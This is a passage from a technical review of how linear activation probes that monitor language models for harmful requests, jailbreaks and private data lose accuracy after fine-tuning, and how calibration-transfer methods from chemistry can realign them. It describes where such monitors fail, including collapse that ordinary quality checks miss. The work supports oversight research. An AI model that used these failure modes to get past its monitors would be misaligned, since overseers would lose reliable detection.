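Since shifts and stretches are so common, the AUC is a poor way to detect that a probe has gone wrong. In the first half of their study, Shire and Kim examined 156 combinations of update and layer, and the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which use only the AUC, flagged two.

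### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cells of the benchmark. The median new probe regained 98% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. For example, if an update had lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, regaining 98% of the loss would bring it back to 0.948. Duan concludes that fine-tuning mostly moves the signal and seldom erases it. However, half of the tested cells recovered less than 98%, and 42 cells are a small part of the benchmark's 2,520.

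Duan also tested three safety adapters trained with different random seeds and found similar losses, with median AUC changes differing by at most 0.024. Probes that read the model's replies lost more accuracy than those that read the prompt, so the problem isn't limited to the last token of the prompt. Both results make the losses more credible, but they don't show whether the signal moved or disappeared.

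Other studies support Duan's conclusion. Shire and Kim trained new probes on updated models, and these had about the same AUC as the original probes had on the old models (the median change was +0.002). Tsatsos's new probes always did slightly better than the originals. But a new probe may not be using the same signal as the old one. The labels of the XSTest prompts can be partly predicted from their wording, so a new probe could regain some accuracy from the wording alone, even if the model had lost some deeper representation of harm.

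Tsatsos's frozen probes also lost less separation than the measured rotations of 30 to 35 degrees would suggest. On the distilled models, they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, while the cosine formula predicts 82% to 86%. This is likely because the probe's weight vector differs slightly from the safety direction. The safety direction can rotate around the weight vector, like the side of a cone around its axis, without changing the angle between them, and this doesn't affect how far apart the scores are. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it is based on four models. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to safety.

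### Why narrow properties may suffer more

Duan conjectures that the personal-information monitor is fragile because fine-tuning easily displaces fine detail, which may lie along directions in which activations vary little.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that for a broad property, such as harmfulness, the averages of the two classes are 30 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 10. For a narrow property, the averages are 3 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Both probes start with an AUC of 0.983. An update then rotates the activations so that each old probe points 10 degrees away from its signal, toward an unrelated direction in which prompts vary with a standard deviation of 10.

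The rotation lowers the AUC of the probe for the broad property only to 0.982. The same rotation adds 10 × sin 10° = 1.7 units of unrelated variation to the scores of the probe for the narrow property, which is more than their original spread, and lowers its AUC to 0.85. But Duan didn't test whether personal information really lies along low-variance directions, and describes the study as "behavioral, not mechanistic".

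The personal-information probe lost more AUC partly because it was weaker to begin with. A weak probe loses more AUC than a strong one when its separation shrinks by the same percentage. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 30-degree rotation lowers an AUC of 0.848 by about 0.035, but an AUC of 0.993 by only about 0.010. The median losses in Duan's benchmark were much further apart (0.089 against 0.005), so the weaker start can't be the whole reason.

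## How do chemists move a calibration from one instrument to another?

Chemists can correct the child instrument's predictions, correct its spectra, or build a calibration that is insensitive to differences between instruments. Correcting the predictions takes few measurements but helps only if they are shifted or stretched. Correcting the spectra can also fix a shifted wavelength scale or blurred peaks, but it requires estimating many more unknowns. In one standard test with maize, the error of a moisture calibration rose from less than 0.01 to 1.6 percentage points on a second instrument, and two common corrections reduced it to 0.43 and 0.24.

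### Why two instruments of the same make disagree

The wavelength scales of two spectrometers rarely match exactly, because the part that separates light into wavelengths sits at a slightly different angle in each one and moves a little as the instrument warms up. According to Spectroscopy's *Universal Calibration* (2025), a shift of a fraction of a nanometre can make a calibration less accurate. The overall level of the readings can differ too. In *Improved Principal Component Analysis (IPCA)*, the same maize sample read about 0.1 absorbance units higher on one spectrometer than on another across the whole spectrum.

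Stray light, which reaches the detector without passing through the sample, may also cause differences between instruments. *Effective Calibration Transfer via Möbius and Affine Transformations* (2017) attributes most differences between near-infrared instruments to it. An absorbance of 1 means that a tenth of the light gets through the sample, and 2 means a hundredth. If stray light adds 1% of the lamp's output, a true absorbance of 2 reads as about 1.7, while 0.5 reads as 0.49. The error depends on the sample's absorbance, so subtracting a constant or multiplying by a fixed factor can't remove it completely.

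### Partial least squares

Most of the calibrations discussed below use partial least squares (PLS), a regression method for data with many overlapping measurements. The maize spectra have 700 wavelengths, but a calibration set may contain only 64 samples. With more coefficients than samples, ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit the calibration set perfectly, and most of them predict new samples poorly.

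PLS first condenses the 700 readings into a few weighted sums. Let X be the table of spectra, with one row per sample, and y the list of laboratory values. The first sum is Xw, where the weights w have a total length of 1 and maximize

covariance(Xw, y)

Each wavelength therefore gets a weight in proportion to how strongly its absorbance varies with the property. PLS finds further sums in the same way, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and then fits an ordinary regression of y on the sums. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used 9 to 15 sums for maize in *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards*. The fitted regression multiplies out to one coefficient per wavelength and an intercept, the same linear formula as before.

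### Correcting the predictions

The oldest method leaves the spectra alone. The chemist applies the parent's calibration to the child's spectra, then fits a straight line that converts the child's predictions into the right values:

corrected value = a × child's prediction + c

Chemists call this slope and bias correction because a is the slope and c is the bias. Suppose the parent measures 9, 11, 13 and 15 percent protein in four wheat samples, and the child measures 10.1, 11.9, 13.7 and 15.5. The line through these points has a = 1.11 and c = −2.22. If the child measures 12.8 for a new sample, the corrected value is 12.0.

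The chemist can also fit the line to laboratory values instead of the parent's predictions. The correction then absorbs any drift in the laboratory method too, which the chemist may not want.

Slope and bias correction works if the child's error depends only on the predicted value. It fails if two samples get the same prediction from the child but different ones from the parent, because both get the same corrected value. It is also risky outside the range of the transfer samples, where a small error in the slope has a larger effect. For an activation monitor, this correction has the same effect as moving the threshold.

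### Correcting one wavelength at a time

In the early days of near-infrared analysis, feed companies had to calibrate every instrument separately. This became impractical as calibration databases grew beyond 1,000 samples. Shenk and Westerhaus (1989), in *Optical instrument calibration system*, patented a way to correct the spectra themselves. A technician measures a set of standard samples on a parent and a child instrument, and software compares the two sets of spectra. It first works out which point on the child's wavelength scale matches each parent wavelength, then fits a line for each matched pair:

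parent absorbance at wavelength j = aⱼ + bⱼ × child absorbance at the matching point

The child instrument stores these numbers and applies them to every new spectrum. In an early test reviewed in Spectroscopy, results for protein, fiber and other feed properties differed less among six child instruments corrected this way than among chemical laboratories.

The method can fix a shifted wavelength scale, a baseline offset and a change in gain, even if these vary along the spectrum. But it uses only one child reading for each parent wavelength. If the child has coarser resolution, each of its readings mixes neighbouring wavelengths, and the chemist needs several readings to separate them.

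### Direct standardization

Direct standardization (DS) lets every child wavelength contribute to every parent wavelength:

X_parent = X_child F + offset

X_parent and X_child contain the spectra of the same transfer samples, measured on the parent and child instruments. F is a matrix of coefficients with one column for each parent wavelength, and the offset has one number per wavelength. Least squares finds the F and offset that bring the converted child spectra as close as possible to the parent spectra.

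A case with only two wavelengths, or channels, shows how this works. Suppose the parent's calibration is

protein = 8 + 15A₁ − 5A₂

and the child has two faults. Its resolution is coarser, so each reading is three quarters its own channel and one quarter the other one, and it adds a baseline of 0.1 to both. Three transfer samples then give these results:

| Sample | Parent's readings (A₁, A₂) | Child's readings (A₁, A₂) | Protein from parent | Protein from child, uncorrected |
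|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 10% | 13% |
| B | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 18% | 17% |
| C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 | 16% | 17% |

Slope and bias correction can't help here. Samples B and C both come out at 17% on the child, but one should be 18% and the other 16%. DS can separate them because it uses both readings. There are three unknowns for each parent channel (two coefficients and an offset) and three samples, so the solution is exact:

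parent A₁ = 1.5 × child A₁ − 0.5 × child A₂ − 0.1
parent A₂ = −0.5 × child A₁ + 1.5 × child A₂ − 0.1

Suppose the child instrument reads 0.7 and 0.9 for a new sample. Without correction, the calibration gives 14% protein. DS converts the readings to 0.5 and 0.9, and the calibration then gives the correct value of 11%.

The chemist can also correct the calibration instead of the spectra. Substituting the two equations into the formula for protein gives

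protein = 7 + 25A₁ − 15A₂

which works directly on the child's readings. A third option, which Mishra and colleagues call backward standardization, is to convert the parent's whole database so that it looks as if it came from the child, and fit a new calibration to that.

Undoing the blur makes the calibration more sensitive to noise, because the new coefficients are larger. If each reading has an independent random error of 0.01, the typical error in the protein estimate is 0.16 points on the parent and 0.29 on the child. No choice of F avoids this, because the child's readings contain less information than the parent's about the difference between the two channels.

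DS assumes that the relationship between the instruments is linear, but stray light makes it nonlinear. It also assumes that the transfer samples vary in the same ways as the samples the child instrument will measure later.

### Why a full matrix needs a window

With 700 wavelengths, F has 490,000 coefficients, and the offset adds 700 more. Thirty transfer samples provide only 21,000 pairs of readings. For each parent wavelength, there are 701 unknowns and 30 equations, so infinitely many matrices reproduce the parent's readings of the transfer samples exactly, including the noise.

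Software usually picks the solution with the smallest coefficients. For a new sample, this solution keeps only the part of the spectrum that resembles some combination of the transfer samples' spectra. If the transfer samples all have about the same moisture, it removes much of the effect of moisture from later spectra.

In 1991 Wang, Veltkamp and Kowalski introduced a remedy, piecewise direct standardization (PDS). It predicts each parent wavelength from a small window of child wavelengths around it. With a window of five, the formula for parent wavelength j is

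parent Aⱼ = offset + f₁Aⱼ₋₂ + f₂Aⱼ₋₁ + f₃Aⱼ + f₄Aⱼ₊₁ + f₅Aⱼ₊₂

where the readings on the right come from the child. There are now 6 unknowns and 30 equations for each parent wavelength. In F, all coefficients are zero except those in a band along the diagonal. The inventors' patent, *Calibration transfer for analytical instruments*, defines "piecewise" as using more than one child reading, but not all of them, for each parent reading.

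The window makes physical sense because a small wavelength shift or a loss of resolution mixes a reading only with its neighbours. The chemist has to choose a width that is large enough to include the matching wavelength but small enough to avoid fitting noise. Because neighbouring readings are almost identical, chemists often fit each window with PLS instead of ordinary least squares. The numbers in an activation vector aren't ordered the way wavelengths are, so PDS doesn't carry over directly to monitors.

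Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to convert only the few PLS sums that the calibration uses. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2019) did this for maize moisture in *PLS Subspace-Based Calibration Transfer for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Quantitative Analysis*. They needed three sums, so they had to estimate nine coefficients instead of 490,000. The error was about 35% lower than with PDS and 2% lower than with a new calibration on the child instrument.

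Procrustes analysis instead restricts what the matrix can do. It allows a shift, a rotation and a single scaling factor s:

X_parent ≈ s X_child Q + offset, with QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q means Q preserves all distances and angles, so it can't amplify noise. It also can't undo the blur in the two-channel example. The blur halved the difference between the channels but left their sum unchanged, and a rotation with a single scaling factor can't stretch one direction more than another.

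These corrections also work for changes other than a new instrument. *Instant quantification of sugars in milk tablets using near-infrared spectroscopy* used DS and PDS to correct for the difference between milk pressed into tablets and the same milk as powder. Spectroscopy's *Calibration Transfer Chemometrics, Part II* (2018) describes a study that used PDS to move a calibration for salt water from 23 to 28.5 °C. The methods need only a systematic change in the readings and a set of samples measured before and after that change.

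### Removing the directions that vary

Some methods don't try to convert one instrument's spectra into the other's. They delete whatever differs between the instruments and calibrate on the rest. In transfer by orthogonal projection, the chemist measures the same samples on both instruments and subtracts one set of spectra from the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, then picks out the main directions of these differences. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the cleaned spectra are

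X_clean = X(I − VVᵀ)

The chemist fits a new calibration to the parent's cleaned spectra and cleans each new spectrum from the child in the same way.

Suppose the only difference between two instruments with two channels is a baseline that raises both readings equally. The direction to remove is then (1, 1), and only the difference A₁ − A₂ remains, which is the same on both instruments. But the formula for protein in the earlier example can also be written as

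protein = 8 + 10(A₁ − A₂) + 5(A₁ + A₂)

The projection deletes the last term along with the baseline. Some other combination of the 700 channels usually predicts protein nearly as well, but if the instruments differ along the same direction as the property being predicted, the projection removes the signal.

External parameter orthogonalization uses the same projection to remove the effect of a known disturbance, such as temperature. Its developers used it to measure the sugar in fruit at any fruit temperature. A chemist who already knows how the disturbance changes the spectra doesn't need to measure the same samples on both instruments.

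Dynamic orthogonal projection also does not need shared samples, but it needs a few samples measured on the child whose laboratory values are known. For each one, it uses the parent's database to estimate what the parent would have read for a sample with the same value. The differences between these "virtual standards" and the child's actual readings give the directions to remove.

### Building a calibration that tolerates differences

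A chemist who knows that a calibration will run on several instruments can include spectra from all of them in the calibration set. PLS then favours combinations of wavelengths that predict protein on every instrument in the set. The calibration may still predict poorly on an instrument that wasn't included, and pooling doesn't remove the differences between instruments. When Igne (2017) combined wheat spectra from several manufacturers' instruments, the spectra still clustered by instrument after standard preprocessing, and Igne then applied DS.

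Data from a second instrument can help when samples are scarce. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) combined spectra of 160 pharmaceutical tablets from a target instrument with spectra of 300 tablets from another instrument. This method had the lowest error of those compared, whichever instrument was the target.

If the calibration already exists, the chemist can add some samples from the child, with their laboratory values, and refit the calibration. Ten new samples have little influence in a database of thousands unless the chemist weights them more heavily. A related approach, linear model correction, starts from the parent's coefficients and adjusts them to fit a few spectra from the child. It assumes that the two instruments need similar coefficients.

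If a new effect has a known spectrum, chemists can simulate the effect by adding that spectrum in varying amounts to the original calibration spectra, then refit the calibration. The effect then has little influence on the new calibration's predictions. Chemists can also use only wavelengths at which the instruments agree. In tests reviewed in *Spectroscopy*, regressions on a few carefully chosen wavelengths had about the same errors on the child instrument as PLS with PDS.

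The simplest sample-free methods rescale each spectrum. The standard normal variate, for example, subtracts the spectrum's own average from every reading and divides by its standard deviation:

new reading = (old reading − average) / standard deviation

This removes any offset or gain that is the same at all wavelengths, but does nothing about a wavelength shift.

### Matching the instruments without laboratory values

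The most ambitious methods use spectra from the child without any laboratory values and without measuring the same samples twice. Machine-learning researchers know this problem as domain adaptation, and *Cloning instruments, model maintenance and calibration transfer* (2024) treats it and calibration transfer as the same problem. One well-known method is domain-invariant PLS. It looks for weighted sums of the absorbances that predict the property on the parent and also have a similar spread on both instruments. In simplified form, it minimizes

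prediction error on the parent + λ × difference in spread between parent and child

where λ sets how much weight the second goal gets.

Mishra and colleagues name two conditions for such methods to work without laboratory values from the child instrument. The first is that a given reading must correspond to the same protein content on both instruments. Raw spectra often violate this condition. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) explains that the protein content affects the spectrum, and the calibration works backward from the spectrum to the protein content. If the child instrument adds a baseline, the same protein content produces a different spectrum. Domain-invariant PLS can succeed only if some combinations of wavelengths are unaffected by the change.

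The second condition is that the samples on the two instruments have a similar range of protein contents. Otherwise the method removes real differences between the samples as if they were differences between the instruments. Mishra and colleagues show this with fruit whose dry matter was distributed differently in the two sets. The method's predictions for the second instrument stayed between 13% and 18%, the dry-matter range of the fruit measured on the first. A monitor adapted this way could make a similar error if harmful prompts were much rarer in the new data than in the training set.

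### Errors before and after transfer

Researchers have tested many of these methods on the same maize data, which the chemometrics company Eigenvector distributes. The set has 80 samples measured on three spectrometers, with laboratory values for moisture, oil, protein and starch. Zhao and colleagues moved calibrations from spectrometer m5 to spectrometer mp6, using 64 samples for calibration and 16 for testing. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on the test samples, in percentage points.

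| Property | Parent | Child, uncorrected | Slope and bias | PDS | Affine method, no shared samples | New calibration on child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture | 0.008 | 1.608 | 0.426 | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.156 |
| Oil | 0.057 | 0.815 | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Protein | 0.101 | 2.097 | 0.191 | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.133 |
| Starch | 0.190 | 2.103 | 0.370 | 0.790 | 0.347 | 0.267 |

Every correction in the table removed most of the error. PDS for starch removed the least, about 62%. Spectroscopy (2013) defines a true transfer as one that gives the same performance on both instruments, whether good or bad. No correction could meet that standard for moisture, because even a new calibration on mp6 had about 20 times the parent's error. Much of the remaining loss in accuracy therefore comes from the instrument rather than the transfer.

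The results for protein and moisture show why the type of fault matters. The uncorrected protein values were about 2 points off but followed the true values closely, with a correlation of 0.96, so slope and bias correction, which fits a straight line, removed most of the error. For moisture the correlation was only 0.82, and PDS, which corrects the spectra, left little more than half as much error as slope and bias correction did. Oil doesn't fit this pattern, because its correlation was 0.79 and yet slope and bias correction did slightly better than both PDS and a new calibration. mp6 probably doesn't measure oil very well.

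The affine method is Zhao and colleagues' own. It applies the parent's PLS calibration to spectra from both instruments and compares how the predictions relate to each PLS sum. It then rotates and shifts the child's predictions to match the parent's. The method had the lowest error of the transfer methods for all four properties, but the test favored it because it requires the samples on the two instruments to cover the same range, and here both instruments measured the same samples. The test set had only 16 samples, so many of the differences between methods are uncertain. The advantage over PDS was statistically significant for moisture and protein, but not for oil and starch.

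Correction can also make things worse. Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on 248 wheat samples, moving a protein calibration between three instruments:

| Move | Uncorrected | Slope and bias | PDS | Affine method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to B2 | 0.720 | 0.468 | 4.090 | 0.414 |
| B1 to B3 | 2.900 | 0.793 | 1.335 | 0.682 |
| B3 to B2 | 1.080 | 0.535 | 1.836 | 0.384 |

In two of the three moves, PDS was worse than no correction. One likely reason is that it had too few transfer samples. The window only helps if it is small compared with the number of samples, but for the last move PDS used 8 samples and a window of 13 wavelengths, which means 14 unknowns for each parent wavelength. The worst result, from B1 to B2, must have another explanation, because there PDS used 7 samples and a window of only 3 wavelengths. These spectra have a reading every 0.5 nanometres, so that window covered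 1 nanometre. Its three readings must have been almost identical, and if the two wavelength scales differed by more than 1 nanometre, the right reading wasn't in the window.

### Which method works best?

No single method is best in every case. Serva, Calore and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*, moved calibrations for 32 properties of butter from a laboratory spectrometer to three handheld ones. They compared DS, PDS, the Shenk-Westerhaus method, dynamic orthogonal projection and a simple offset at each wavelength. For all five methods, they provided the same 20 butter samples measured on both instruments, plus 10 samples measured on the handheld device that had known laboratory values. The best method varied with both the device and the property. PDS was most often the best on one device. On the other two, the best results were spread more evenly across the methods,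 and dynamic orthogonal projection did well.

The choice of device also made a large difference. On average, the best corrected calibrations explained 62% and 57% of the variation in the test samples on two devices, but only 35% on the third, whose raw spectra were the least similar to the laboratory instrument's.

For 30 of the 32 properties, the best transferred calibration had a lower error than the laboratory instrument. This result is probably too favorable. For each property, Serva and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of transfer method and preprocessing, using the same 19 test samples on which they reported the error. Some of those combinations will have done better by luck.

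Mishra and colleagues also conclude that there is "no single golden technique", and recommend choosing by what the chemist is able to measure:

| What is available | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| The same stable samples on both instruments | DS, PDS or another method based on transfer samples |
| A few samples with laboratory values on the child | Dynamic orthogonal projection |
| Spectra from the child without laboratory values | Domain-invariant PLS |
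| Spectra that differ mainly by shifted peaks | Software that realigns the peaks |

Mishra and colleagues think the classic methods are enough for two identical instruments in the same laboratory, because measuring the transfer samples is easy. Sample-free methods become necessary when the parent instrument is far away or broken, or when the child is a consumer device whose owner can't do a chemical analysis. As of their 2021 review, commercial software didn't include these newer methods, and they found public code for only three of those designed for conventional calibrations.

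## Can a probe be corrected after fine-tuning without new labels?

A probe can usually be corrected without new labels if the new model still represents the property. A lab can run the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, work out how the activations have moved, and adjust the old probe to match. Duan tried this after fine-tuning and counted all 111 cells that needed repair as successes, but used a lenient standard and didn't check whether the old thresholds still worked.

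### The procedure

Realignment takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts like those the monitor will see in use. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run each prompt through both models and record the activations at the layer and token position that the probe reads. If the probe reads replies, give both models the same recorded reply, because otherwise the two activations belong to different texts.
3. Fit a matrix A and an offset c that convert the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible: x_old ≈ A x_new + c.
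4. Apply the frozen probe to the converted activations.

This is direct standardization, with the new model as the child instrument and the prompts as transfer samples. (A is the transpose of the chemists' F, because they write each spectrum as a row.) As with the protein formula, the lab can correct the probe instead of the activations:

w · (A x_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · x_new + (w · c + b)

The realigned probe has the weights Aᵀw and the offset w · c + b. Once the lab has computed these, it no longer needs A. The monitor still calculates one dot product, so realignment requires no extra computation when it runs. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the new weights take up 16 KB, as Alpman and Altun note.

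In the earlier toy example of a 90-degree rotation, the map that undoes the rotation turns (p, q) into (q, −p), so the harmful prompt's new activation (−1, 3) becomes (3, 1) again. Combining this map with the old weights (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the probe that separates the rotated prompts perfectly. The calculation does not use the fact that one of the prompts is harmful.

The prompts used to fit the map have to be relevant to the probe's task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) moved a toxicity probe between two Qwen models of different sizes. The probe's AUC was 0.596 when the map was fitted only on movie reviews, compared with 0.902 when it was fitted on safety-related text.

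### The old probe supplies the labels

With 4,096 numbers per activation, the map A has almost 17 million coefficients. A lab with one probe can instead fit a regression with 4,097 unknowns that predicts the old probe's scores from the new activations. This gives exactly the same result as fitting A and then applying the probe's weights w, because least squares fits each old coordinate separately and the old score is a weighted sum of those coordinates plus an offset. The smaller regression saves computing and storage, but it needs as many prompts, because fitting A is equivalent to running 4,096 such regressions on the same prompts.

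Lee and Kondor's results fit this. They compared a map of the full activation with a map of only the directions that their probes read. Both maps gave the same average AUC at all five sample sizes, from 100 to 76,000.

A lab can therefore realign a probe after deleting the old model if it has kept the prompts and the old probe's scores on them. To realign a different probe later, it would need to have kept the old model's full activations on those prompts.

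The realigned probe also learns the old probe's mistakes. If the old probe gave high scores to harmless questions about killing a computer process, the realigned probe is trained to do the same.

Realignment is also questionable for monitors meant to detect something about the model itself. Nutter and colleagues trained false beliefs into a Qwen model, and their truth probe then did worse at telling real things from fictional ones. A map fitted on such statements would push the probe back toward the old model's beliefs. This would raise the AUC but make the probe a worse guide to what the new model believes.

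### Why a linear map might be enough

Lee and Kondor prove that if two models always produce the same outputs, a linear map connects their final activations. At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix U to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a second model gets the same scores from its own activation h′ and matrix U′, so that U′h′ = Uh. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so U′ normally has independent columns, and the equation has the solution

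h′ = (U′ᵀU′)⁻¹U′ᵀU h

The map is a fixed matrix times h. If the models also add a constant to each token's score, the map may need an offset, which makes it affine. Lee and Kondor also show that when models' outputs nearly agree, their final activations are nearly related by a linear map.

For monitors, this is encouraging but not conclusive. The proof covers the last layer, while developers often probe a middle layer. Fine-tuning is also meant to change the model's outputs. Experiments are needed to test whether a linear map is good enough after a real update.

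### Duan's repair test

Duan compared five options, in order of increasing effort: leaving the probe alone, realigning it, recalibrating its scores, training a small classifier on a few labeled examples, and retraining the probe on a full set of labels. For each cell, Duan chose the first option that regained at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, so the maps weren't tailored to particular monitors.

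The test covered 216 cells, 54 for each monitor. In 105 of them, the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair. Realignment met the standard in the other 111: 51 for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal-compliance.

The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, depending on the update. Realignment restored them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmful-request probes ended at 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

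Duan also ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other fitted the map to shuffled pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts. The probes performed much worse with either control than with no repair. The improvement therefore depends on pairing the two models' activations for the same prompt.

### How much does the test show?

A repair counted as successful if it brought the AUC to at least 0.70 or regained half of the lost AUC. This standard was easy to meet. In Duan's main benchmark, 86% of the fine-tuned cells had an AUC of at least 0.70 without any repair. Regaining half of the lost AUC can also leave a monitor much weaker than before. Suppose an update lowers a probe's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85 and realignment raises it to 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from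 50% to 19% after the update and rises to only 30% after realignment.

Duan's reported AUCs after repair are much better than this standard requires. They are also about as good as one could expect, since new probes trained with labels regained a median of 98% of the loss in Duan's earlier check. But Duan gives the "best" AUC achieved without labels and doesn't explain how the best was chosen. If Duan tried several maps and chose the best one using the labeled test prompts, the figures are somewhat too high, and the choice required labels. Duan also doesn't report the type of map, the number of prompts used to fit it, or recall after the repair.

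No cell needed score calibration, but this result is uninformative because calibration can't change the AUC and so could never have been selected. If an update had only shifted or stretched a monitor's scores, as most of Shire and Kim's updates appear to have done, Duan's test would have classed the monitor as not stale enough to repair, even if it now missed half of the harmful prompts. Duan acknowledges that the test couldn't compare the options above realignment, because no cell reached them.

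The lab should set a new threshold after realignment. A map with an offset converts the new scores back to the old scale, which in principle corrects the threshold too, but least squares pulls its predictions toward the average. If the new activations explain 80% of the variation in the old scores, the realigned scores have only 89% of the old spread (the square root of 0.8), so fewer prompts reach the old threshold. Alpman and Altun advise setting the new threshold using harmless prompts of the kind the monitor will see.

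Some probes don't need realignment. In the models Tsatsos studied, the frozen probes scored at most about 0.03 AUC below newly trained ones. Realignment could have improved them only slightly, and a map fitted on too few prompts or the wrong ones could have made them worse, so it makes sense to test the unchanged probe first.

### Probes that had stopped working

The typical losses in Duan's study were moderate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested realignment on probes that had failed almost completely. The models were tiny, with eight layers and 256 numbers per activation, and were trained on stories made by filling in a template with names, places and objects. In all three runs, probes fitted to the earlier version of the model fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of continued training.

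Dingeto fitted an affine map on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations, and it restored full accuracy in all nine cases, so the information the probe needed was still in the activations. However, six of the nine cases appear to be pairs of models trained separately from different random starting points. If so, only three show that realignment works on a single model before and after further training.

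Dingeto also tested how complex the map has to be, using two pairs of separately trained models and one model that had been trained further. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can use only one or four directions of the activation, recovered almost none, but a rank of 16 to 64 was enough to recover nearly all of it.

For any single linear probe, there is a rank-1 map that works as well as the full one, because the probe reads only one direction. A rank of 1 still isn't enough here because a rank-1 map fitted to reproduce the whole activation will favor the direction in which activations vary most, and the probe may not use that direction. The story probes also had to distinguish up to 20 names, which takes more than one direction.

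In a related experiment with larger models, Lee and Kondor used about 21,000 different unlabeled texts to move probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model that Alibaba built from the same base model.

| Probe | AUC on Qwen2.5-7B | AUC on the Coder model after realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.793 |
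| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.838 |

Four of the five probes kept nearly all their accuracy. The jailbreaking probe, which is meant to detect attempts to get around a model's safety training, lost 0.136. It would still pass Duan's rule because its AUC is above 0.70.

### When no map can help

Realignment can't recover a signal that the new model no longer carries. Dingeto produced this failure, called collapse, by training models to bring their activations closer to simplified reconstructions of themselves. The training removed the details that the reconstructions left out. Newly trained probes lost accuracy too, so realignment had nothing left to recover. The models predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary check of model quality would have missed the problem.

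This was an unusual training goal, but Dingeto also found that new probes performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning. Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to make 64 chosen words easy for a probe to detect in its activations. New probes could then tell whether those words had appeared recently with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without the special training goal, the AUC of new probes had fallen to between 0.83 and 0.85. After 2,000 steps it was about 0.80, almost the same as in a model that never had the special training.

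Words outside the chosen set were as easy to detect at the end as at the start, so fine-tuning removed only what the special training had added. Applying the special training goal at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. A lab that trains a model to be easier to monitor may have to continue that training through every later update.

A lab can look for this kind of loss without labels by testing the map on held-out prompts. If the new activations can't predict the old scores on those prompts, the signal may be gone. A good fit is less informative, because most unlabeled prompts are harmless, and the map could work well on those and still fail on the harmful ones.

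### Limiting the map

With 1,000 prompts and 4,097 unknowns for each old coordinate, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. Chemists address this problem with piecewise direct standardization, which relies on neighbouring wavelengths. Activations have no such neighbours, because swapping coordinates 5 and 3,000 throughout a model, along with the matching weights, would not change its outputs.

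A one-coordinate window does make sense after fine-tuning, because coordinate 5 of the new model started out as coordinate 5 of the old one. The lab can fit a separate line for each coordinate, much as Shenk and Westerhaus did for each wavelength. This corrects shifts and stretches but can't undo a rotation.

Other ways to limit the map don't depend on the order of the coordinates. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes several for search engines, which have a similar problem when the model that turns documents into vectors changes. The table gives the number of unknowns in each map for activations with 4,096 numbers.

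| Map | Unknowns | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix with offset | 16.8 million | Any affine change |
| Rotation only (Procrustes) | 8.4 million | Rotations |
| Rank 64 with offset | 0.5 million | Changes that 64 directions can capture |
| One scale and offset per coordinate | 8,192 | Shifts and stretches |

Vejendla also tested a small neural network, which can correct nonlinear changes. But a lab can't merge a nonlinear map into a linear probe, so it would have to run the network on every prompt. For text, Vejendla reports that maps fitted on 20,000 pairs reach 95% to 99% of the search accuracy of a full upgrade. These figures are hard to trust, because the reported accuracy without any map is 59% to 72%. The two text models were trained separately and produce vectors of different lengths (384 and 768 numbers), so a search without a map should hardly work.

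A ridge penalty, which Lee and Kondor used, keeps all the coefficients but discourages large ones. The fit minimizes

squared error + λ × sum of squared coefficients

where a larger λ means smaller coefficients. With few prompts, this pulls the new probe's weights toward zero. For a fine-tuned model, it may be better to pull them toward the old probe's weights w, by minimizing

squared error in predicting the old scores + λ × |v − w|²

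where v is the new weight vector. The probe would then change only as far as the prompts gave it reason to, much as linear model correction does in chemistry. Neither Duan nor Dingeto reports trying this.

A rotation is safer when prompts are scarce because it can't amplify noise, but in Dingeto's small models it recovered only half of the lost accuracy. When Alpman and Altun moved probes between separately released models, a rotation did better than more flexible maps, the opposite of Dingeto's ranking.

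## Can a probe be carried over to a different model?

A probe can often be carried over to a different model if it detects a property of the prompt. Using only unlabeled text, Alpman and Altun moved probes between models from different developers. On three of their four main tasks, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC (AUC minus 0.5) that new probes trained on the receiving model achieved. Other transfers have failed completely, and there is not yet a reliable way to predict a failure without labels.

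### Why the old weights don't work

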